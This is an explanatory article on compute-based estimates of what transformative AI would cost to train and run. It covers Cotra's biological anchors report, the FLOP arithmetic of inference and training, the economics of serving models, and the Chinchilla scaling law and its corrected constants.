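# Compute-based estimates of what transformative AI would cost to train and to run

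## What the estimates measure and the terms they use

Compute-based estimates of transformative AI are attempts to work out how much arithmetic it would take to create an AI system that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and how much it would take to run that system. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, and both creating and using it consist of additions and multiplications on computer chips. The field calls the amount of this arithmetic *compute*. The best-known estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

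The training estimate helps predict when such a system could first exist, because somebody has to be able to afford to train it. The running estimate helps predict its effects after that. A model that costs billions to train but pennies an hour to run could do the work of millions of people within months, while one that costs more per hour than the people it would replace might change very little for years.

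No existing system meets the definition of transformative AI, so estimates of what it would cost to train and run draw on two kinds of evidence. The first is the human brain, a physical object that does a finite amount of processing and can do science and run companies. Cotra treats it as a "proof of concept", in the words of a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. The second is the record of AI models, whose performance has improved with training compute regularly enough that people extrapolate the trend.

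Nobody involved claims that the estimates are very precise. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her report, described the report's numbers as "very much in flux". In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set bounds on timelines, which can rule out some possibilities even when they are wide. Cotra's separate approaches give central estimates from about 10^28 to about 10^41 operations, and even the lowest is about four thousand times what Google used to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

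### Parameters, tokens and operations

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that make it up, and N is how many it has. In a *forward pass*, the computer combines the text so far with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition to compute a probability for each possible next token. Running a finished model takes only forward passes.

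Training adds a *backward pass*. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token, then works back through its calculation to determine whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have improved the prediction. It adjusts the parameters slightly in those directions and moves on to more text. The number of training tokens, D, can be in the trillions.

One addition or multiplication in this process is a *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation. FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like miles and miles per hour. Writers often blur the two by adding an "s" to FLOP, so it is worth checking which one a source means. The total FLOP used to train a model is its *training compute*, C.

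Because these totals are so large, people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, 10^27 FLOP would keep a standard laptop busy for 30 million years, which implies a speed of roughly 10^12 FLOP/s. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that a training run of that size needs at least 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI. A run of 10^26 FLOP, one order of magnitude smaller, would take the laptop three million years, or at least 20,000 GPUs running for as long as You's 200,000. It would use about forty times as much compute as training PaLM did.

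A run of this size is neither unusual nor small by the standards of December 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that month that most of the models it had released during the year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that this total covers all of training, not just the first stage. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more, and guessed that one of them used around 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

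### Pretraining, loss and what comes after

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model goes through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token. The measure of success is the *loss*. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

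A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model would have a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as guessing a fair coin toss. Because the loss is the natural log of perplexity, some sources call it "log-perplexity".

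The same quantity also measures how well a model can compress text. A token the model gave a probability of one eighth takes three bits to record, and a token it gave one half takes one bit, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss this way in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

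Loss does not register the next stage. In *reinforcement learning* the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as an honest and helpful assistant among the things models pick up this way. He compared the pretraining loss of several models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026):

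| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by as much as 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four and still scores below o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this "inference-time scaling" and attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to it. Generating the extra tokens takes FLOP every time someone uses the model, so part of the improvement comes with a higher running cost.

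### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy began using the term *transformative AI* in 2016 for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra applied the idea to software. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting transformative AI*, she described a program or set of programs with as much impact on the world as those revolutions had.

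Her report also defines transformative AI numerically, as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable to do so. Growth sped up by that much between the period before 1700, when it was about 0.1% a year, and the period after 1850, when it was about 1%. From today's 2–3% a year, another tenfold acceleration would mean 20–30%, at which rate the world economy more than doubles in four years. The definition depends on running cost because a system that is expensive to run is profitable in fewer places.

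This is a far stricter test than the everyday meaning of "transformative". Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect something milder. To show what it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

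Because "as big as the industrial revolution" is hard to turn into a specification, forecasters use narrower definitions. Cotra uses a "transformative model", a single trained model whose many running copies would together have the required impact. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several competing definitions, including AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Other forecasters use a remote worker, a system that can do any job a person could do from a laptop. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) uses a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, whose "Superhuman AI Researcher" has to automate all of AI research and development but nothing else.

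These targets need not take the same amount of training compute. An automated AI researcher could meet its definition and still be useless at law or nursing, while a remote worker could not. The compute also depends on how long a model must think about a task before it gets feedback. On Cotra's figures, training takes about 10^32 FLOP if the model can learn the relevant skills from feedback that arrives after one second to 15 minutes of thinking. If feedback takes days to decades of thinking, the figure is nearer 10^37 FLOP, a hundred thousand times more for a model with the same brain-sized processing power.

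According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra would probably have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. That seems right, because a comparison with the whole human brain changes little when the definition describes the economy differently. But two estimates that use different stand-ins for transformative AI, such as automated AI research and 20% economic growth, can disagree without either being wrong.

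### From a training requirement to a running cost

Most of the estimates consist of the same few links, whatever target they choose:

1. *Training requirement.* Estimate the FLOP it would take to train the target system with the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra's year is 2020.
2. *Model size.* Work out how many parameters a model with that much training compute would sensibly have. The usual guide is the Chinchilla law, a finding about how best to divide compute between more parameters and more training tokens.
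3. *FLOP per token.* Convert the size into the operations needed to process or produce one token, about two for every parameter the model uses.
4. *Cost.* Multiply by the price of a FLOP, once for the training run and again for every token the finished model handles.
5. *Better algorithms.* Lower the requirement for each later year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

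A training requirement assumes the algorithms of a stated year, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" is not a prediction that anyone will ever perform 10^32 operations. If algorithms become a thousand times more efficient after 2020, 10^29 FLOP would be enough.

Forecasters can also estimate training compute from model size. The approaches to which Cotra gave the most weight start from the brain's processing power, infer how many parameters a comparable model would have, and then estimate the compute needed to train it. Someone who starts from the example of 10^26 FLOP works in the opposite direction, from training compute to a plausible size and then to a cost per token. Both methods rely on the same relation between size and compute, so an error in that relation affects both.

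### Why forecasters count compute

Compute is easier to measure than the other ingredients of AI progress because it comes in units, while data quality and algorithmic cleverness have no standard measure. Epoch AI's summary gives evidence that compute was also the scarce ingredient. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on more powerful hardware. When Epoch AI wrote the summary in 2022, compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012.

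That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the figure of 44 comes from a study of image-recognition programs, and progress there need not match progress in language models. More recent evidence also suggests that algorithms play a larger part. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said training compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect and much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data and found something compatible. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown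 calls* reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. That finding covers only the speed-up and leaves open how much of the underlying progress still comes from compute.

The FLOP count is still a useful measure because the estimates already adjust for better algorithms. But their results now depend more on that adjustment, which is harder to measure than the FLOP count.

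The total for a training run excludes the failed experiments that led up to it and the salaries of the people who ran them. Cotra's method also assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once someone can pay for the computing power. Karnofsky lists this assumption among the reasons her forecast might be too early. Training by trial and error requires a set-up in which the model can attempt the task a huge number of times, and for a task such as writing an original scientific paper, that set-up might be too difficult to build however many chips are available. Still, Karnofsky thinks the forecast is more likely to be too late than too early. For example, companies might combine many specialised systems, each paid for by its own market, and automate science without any single enormous training run.

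## How many operations a model needs per token

The rule of two FLOP per parameter for each token (f ≈ 2N) comes from counting multiplications and additions. By the same count, training on a token takes three times as many operations, about 6N. Both figures need adjusting for long texts and for many of the models that companies run today.

### Why running a model costs 2N and training it costs 6N

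Inside a language model, each token is a list of numbers, and each layer turns one list into another. To get an output number, the computer multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights of this kind. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and needs six multiplications and about six additions. Since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, a forward pass through N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

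Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists exceptions to the rule. The table that stores a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary adds parameters but no arithmetic, because the computer only looks up a row. Image-recognition networks often slide one small set of weights across a whole picture, so each weight is used many times. These exceptions matter little in large language models, where the counting convention is a more likely source of error. Chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some software counts the pair as one FLOP. Chip specifications usually count two, as does Epoch AI, so figures for the same model can differ by a factor of two.

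Training adds the backward pass. At each layer this takes two calculations, one to find how each weight should change and one to carry the error back to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, the two passes together cost 6N, and training on D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND

Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass. The first layer skips half the backward work because no layer comes before it. Updating the weights also takes arithmetic, but the computer makes only one update per batch, so this adds very few operations per token when batches are large. Large language models have many layers and train on large batches, so a ratio of two is a good approximation for them. Reinforcement learning takes more operations per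 token, because the computer has to generate an attempt (2N) before it can train on it (6N).

For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, the formula fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, at about 1.7 × 10^25. The developer could train 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion tokens or a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The larger model would need ten times as many operations per token, so running costs depend heavily on the choice of N, which the Chinchilla law addresses.

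When a developer discloses neither N nor D, forecasters can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed per chip and *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models. Cotra assumed 25% for big projects that try to optimise, while Google reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, 20,000 of them would take a little over six months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and about three months at 60%. This method can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two when only the developer knows the utilisation.

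### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models do not use all their parameters for every token. A layer has an *attention* part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feedforward* part, which processes each token separately. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the feedforward part has many versions, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. The feedforward part then uses only the chosen experts' parameters.

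As Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out, the N in the 2N rule then has to be the number of active parameters:

N(active) = N(attention) + N(feedforward) / s + N(output layer)

Here s is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. A model with 64 experts that uses 8 per token has s = 8. The attention and output parameters are not divided by s because every token uses all of them.

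DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with downloadable weights in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for a given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rules give:

- FLOP per token: 2 × 37 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^10
- Pretraining compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count, rather than the number active per token, would give a pretraining figure of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too high. The model has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but needs about half as much arithmetic per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about thirty times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

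### Long contexts

The 2N rule leaves out part of the work of attention. For every token, each layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are short lists of numbers. To bring in earlier information, the layer compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, then averages the earlier values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily. The 2N rule includes the operations that produce the queries, keys and values, but not the comparing and averaging, which use no weights and take more operations as the text gets longer.

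Comparing two lists of length d takes about 2d FLOP, and adding one value into the average takes another 2d. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called *heads*. For each new token the extra cost is

4 × layers × heads × d × (tokens so far)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 64 heads, with d = 128, so each earlier token adds 2.6 million FLOP:

| Tokens so far | Weights (2N) | Attention | Total FLOP for the next token |
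|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.03 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.3 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 53,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| 128,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^11 | 4.8 × 10^11 |

The extra term hardly matters for a short question, but the 2N rule leaves out more than half of the operations when a coding agent works with a hundred thousand tokens of files and notes.

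These figures assume that the computer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *KV cache*. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, that would mean processing about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000, over 900 times as many. The cache makes long conversations practical, but it takes up memory, and the chips have to read all of it for each new token.

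### Per token, per answer and per second

The compute needed for an answer depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the FLOP per token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, excluding the attention term. Epoch AI models a general request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so an answer takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. Generating 10,000 reasoning tokens first would double the total. A request with 128,000 input tokens, which coding agents can reach, would take more than 8 × 10^15 FLOP.

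FLOP per second is the relevant figure for comparing a model with a human worker or a brain. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, Kimi K2.6 needs about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate text. An agent that also reads 25 new tokens for each one it produces would need 26 times as much. However, much of an agent's input repeats what it processed a step earlier, and the provider can reuse the stored keys and values for that part. The number of AI workers that a given number of chips could run therefore depends heavily on how much each worker reads.

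Serving a model takes memory as well as arithmetic, and memory is often the scarcer of the two. Two or three ordinary laptops, at about 10^12 FLOP/s each, could do the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6 as fast as it generates text, but they could not hold its weights, which fill 500 gigabytes even after heavy compression.

### Why FLOP understates the cost of generating text

A chip must fetch each weight from memory before its arithmetic units can multiply by it. If weights are stored as 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), generating one token for one user takes two FLOP per weight, or one FLOP per byte fetched. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that an H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

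Providers get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for a whole batch of requests. Erdil gives the chip time per token, in the simplest case, as the larger of two terms:

time per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / R )

where p is the number of bytes per weight, b the number of requests in the batch, B the rate at which the chip fetches bytes and R its speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time for fetching weights and shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the time for arithmetic and stays the same. They are equal when b = pR / 2B, which is about 295 requests on an H100 with 16-bit weights. Only at that point does the cost of a token match its FLOP count.

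In a mixture-of-experts model, batching also makes the chips fetch many of the weights that a single request would leave unused. One request might need only an eighth of the expert weights, but different requests need different experts. If the routing were random and each token used one expert in eight, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 32 would need about 99% of the experts. The chips would then fetch nearly the whole model, although the arithmetic for each token uses only a small part of it.

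Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because every conversation has its own. Singh calculates that the cache for Llama 3 70B takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, so one conversation of 128,000 tokens adds 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, generating one token at a context of 100,000 tokens means fetching 36 gigabytes of cache for each user and 244 gigabytes of weights shared by all users in the batch. With more than about seven users in the batch, the chips spend more time fetching caches than weights.

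Reading a prompt costs much less per token than writing an answer because the whole prompt is available at the start. The chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic limits the speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two phases. Erdil estimates that H100s serving Llama 3 70B at practical speeds use about 17% of their peak arithmetic rate while writing and probably 50% or more while reading. Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which is roughly the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

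Developers often accept more arithmetic in exchange for less memory traffic, so ranking such designs by FLOP alone would put them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of its keys and values, which makes the cache far smaller but quadruples the arithmetic of attention compared with a standard design. As a result, Erdil finds, arithmetic rather than memory often becomes the limit for such models once the context reaches about ten thousand tokens. The extra arithmetic also means that the figure of 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3 holds only for short texts. *Speculative decoding* uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the large model to check all the guesses in one pass. It wastes arithmetic on wrong guesses, but Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

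The chip time a FLOP takes also depends on numerical precision. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and smaller numbers take less time to fetch from memory. In Erdil's model, storing the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost per token by about two thirds, although Llama still needs 2N operations per token. Rounding the weights can make answers worse, which limits how far providers can reduce precision. Developers usually train models at higher precision than they serve them, so a training FLOP may take more chip time than an inference FLOP.

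Erdil's model matches the speeds and prices of commercial providers reasonably well without any fitting. Epoch AI's first calculation for Kimi models overestimated measured output by a factor of five on average, though by less in the most efficient tests. After fitting the model to 111 test runs, Epoch AI concluded that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The fitted model implies that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but 500 million for requests with 128,000. That is a 40-fold drop, whereas the 2N rule, applied to input and output together, would predict a 14-fold drop. The attention term and the cache account for most of the difference.

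Because of these gaps, Epoch AI now rates chips with a separate index for serving AI agents. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that by this measure the capacity of all the AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Their peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. The index is also a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it on a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Still, a forecast of the supply of AI labour based on FLOP/s would have missed much of that year's growth.

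### How large the models of 2026 are

Companies that release a model's weights also reveal its size. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. These totals are a poor guide to FLOP per token because the models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 used the same share as Kimi K2.6, 3.2%, it would have about 90 billion active parameters and need about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. That share varies between models, though, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%.

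OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, but one way to estimate them is from prices. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, its model from April 2026, as Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per token to serve and is probably a good deal larger. This estimate depends on the guess about profit margins, and a model can also cost more per token because it handles longer contexts or responds faster.

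Informal estimates for the largest closed models of 2026 go up to about 10 trillion total parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. A model of that size would need 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, forty times as much as Kimi K2.6. These estimates are the model sizes that would suit an assumed pretraining run of more than 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that the assumption is too high for most of them. A smaller run would usually mean a smaller model. The FLOP per token of a leading closed model is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

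## The Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed amount of training compute, a model with too few parameters cannot capture all the learnable patterns in its training text, and one with too many is trained on too little text to set them well. An intermediate size gives the lowest loss. Large runs are too expensive for finding this size by trial and error, so researchers train hundreds of small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. Most of the field uses the formula and rule of thumb from a 2022 study by the AI lab DeepMind, which trained a model called Chinchilla to test them.

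### The earlier advice to build bigger models

DeepMind revised an earlier answer from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss follows *power laws*, in which each doubling of a quantity, such as the number of parameters, multiplies the loss by the same factor. When a model had plenty of text, doubling its parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

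They also worked out how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with the compute budget:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Under the scaling law that preceded Chinchilla, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens, so using extra compute to enlarge the model seemed to reduce loss more than using it to train on more text.

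Developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only half a token per parameter.

### DeepMind's experiments and the test of Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

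1. *Training curves.* They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each. For every amount of compute they picked the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the winners. This gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.
2. *Fixed budgets.* They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. On a chart of loss against size, each budget produces a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. This gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D.
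3. *A loss formula.* They fitted a single equation to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from it. This gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use roughly three times as many of each. In a comparison at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan's rule gives.

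The larger test was Chinchilla itself. DeepMind took the compute it had spent on Gopher, roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and used it to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
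| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Not all of this gain comes from the new split, because DeepMind also changed the *optimiser*, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. In DeepMind's tests on a smaller model, the new optimiser alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla and Gopher were also the only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, the gap is wide, and Chinchilla needs a quarter of the arithmetic for each token it produces.

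### The loss formula and the best split

The third method produced the equation that people now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The last two terms are the *reducible loss*, which a developer can lower by using more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

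The constants apply to one text dataset and one way of splitting it into tokens, so a floor of 1.69 doesn't conflict with the losses of about 0.9 that OpenAI's models reached on different text.

The best split follows from the formula and the rule that training takes about 6ND operations:

1. *Replace D.* If the budget is C, then D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
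2. *Find the lowest point.* Adding parameters shrinks the size term but leaves less compute for tokens, which raises the data term. At the best size the two effects cancel and the derivative of L with respect to N is zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. *Solve for N.* Substituting D = C/(6N) again gives N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). The best size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)).
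4. *Put N back into the loss.* The size term A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). By step 2 the data term is always a fixed multiple of the size term, so the whole reducible loss falls at this rate.

If α and β are equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the best model size grows faster than the best amount of data, so the number of tokens per parameter falls as compute increases. A fixed rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" therefore works across different amounts of compute only if the two exponents are close.

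### The error in the published constants

The three methods agree less closely than their exponents suggest. For a model with a trillion parameters, the training-curve method gives an optimal training budget of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, while the loss formula gives 5.7 × 10^26. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20.

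Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They worked at Epoch AI and did not have DeepMind's data, so they rebuilt 245 of the runs from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They left out five runs with extremely little text per parameter and fitted the same formula to the rest:

| | E | A | B | α | β | Tokens per parameter |
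|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 20 |

They identified two mistakes. First, the paper rounds β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, the rounding makes the data term 13% too large. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this second mistake. The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported that the exponent for N lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

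The correction substantially raises estimates of running cost. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the original constants imply an optimal model size of about 420 billion parameters, and the refitted constants imply about a trillion. Estimates based on the 2022 paper's constants therefore understate the FLOP per token of a Chinchilla-optimal model by more than half.

Even the corrected fit is uncertain at that scale. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. At 10^26 FLOP, that range corresponds to between 2 trillion and 650 billion parameters. The largest runs behind the fit used several thousand times less compute, so small errors in the exponents can become large errors when the fit is extrapolated.

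The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not depend much on how DeepMind counted parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the model designs it lists. They refitted the formula with three different counts, and each gave a ratio of about 20.

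### Twenty tokens per parameter, and how much it matters

The usual rule of thumb is therefore D ≈ 20N. For 10^26 FLOP it gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, close to the refitted formula's optimum of a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. The refitted formula also shows what happens when a developer chooses a different size and spends the same 10^26 FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Share of the budget that would reach the same loss with the best split |
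|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 167 trillion | 1,700 | 1.902 | 18% |
| 0.25 trillion | 67 trillion | 270 | 1.888 | 51% |
| 0.5 trillion | 33 trillion | 67 | 1.882 | 84% |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 17 | 1.880 | 100% |
| 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 | 1.882 | 85% |
| 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 1 | 1.888 | 52% |
| 10 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 0.2 | 1.902 | 18% |

The loss changes little with model size near the optimum. A model half or twice the best size has a loss only 0.002 higher, and over the whole hundredfold range of sizes the loss changes by about 1%.

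These differences look larger when expressed as compute. With the refitted constants, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), so ten times the compute removes only about a third of it, and halving it takes about fifty times the compute. Missing the best model size by a factof two is equivalent to wasting 15% of the run's compute, and missing it by a factor of ten is equivalent to wasting 80%.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the fixed-budget method, which Meta used to plan Llama 3 405B, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The method assumes that each loss curve is a parabola. Real loss curves are lopsided, and test runs are often not centred on the lowest point, so the estimate can be wrong. Czech and colleagues reanalysed Meta's published data and found that the method overestimates the best number of training tokens by about 60%, an error that would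 cost 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

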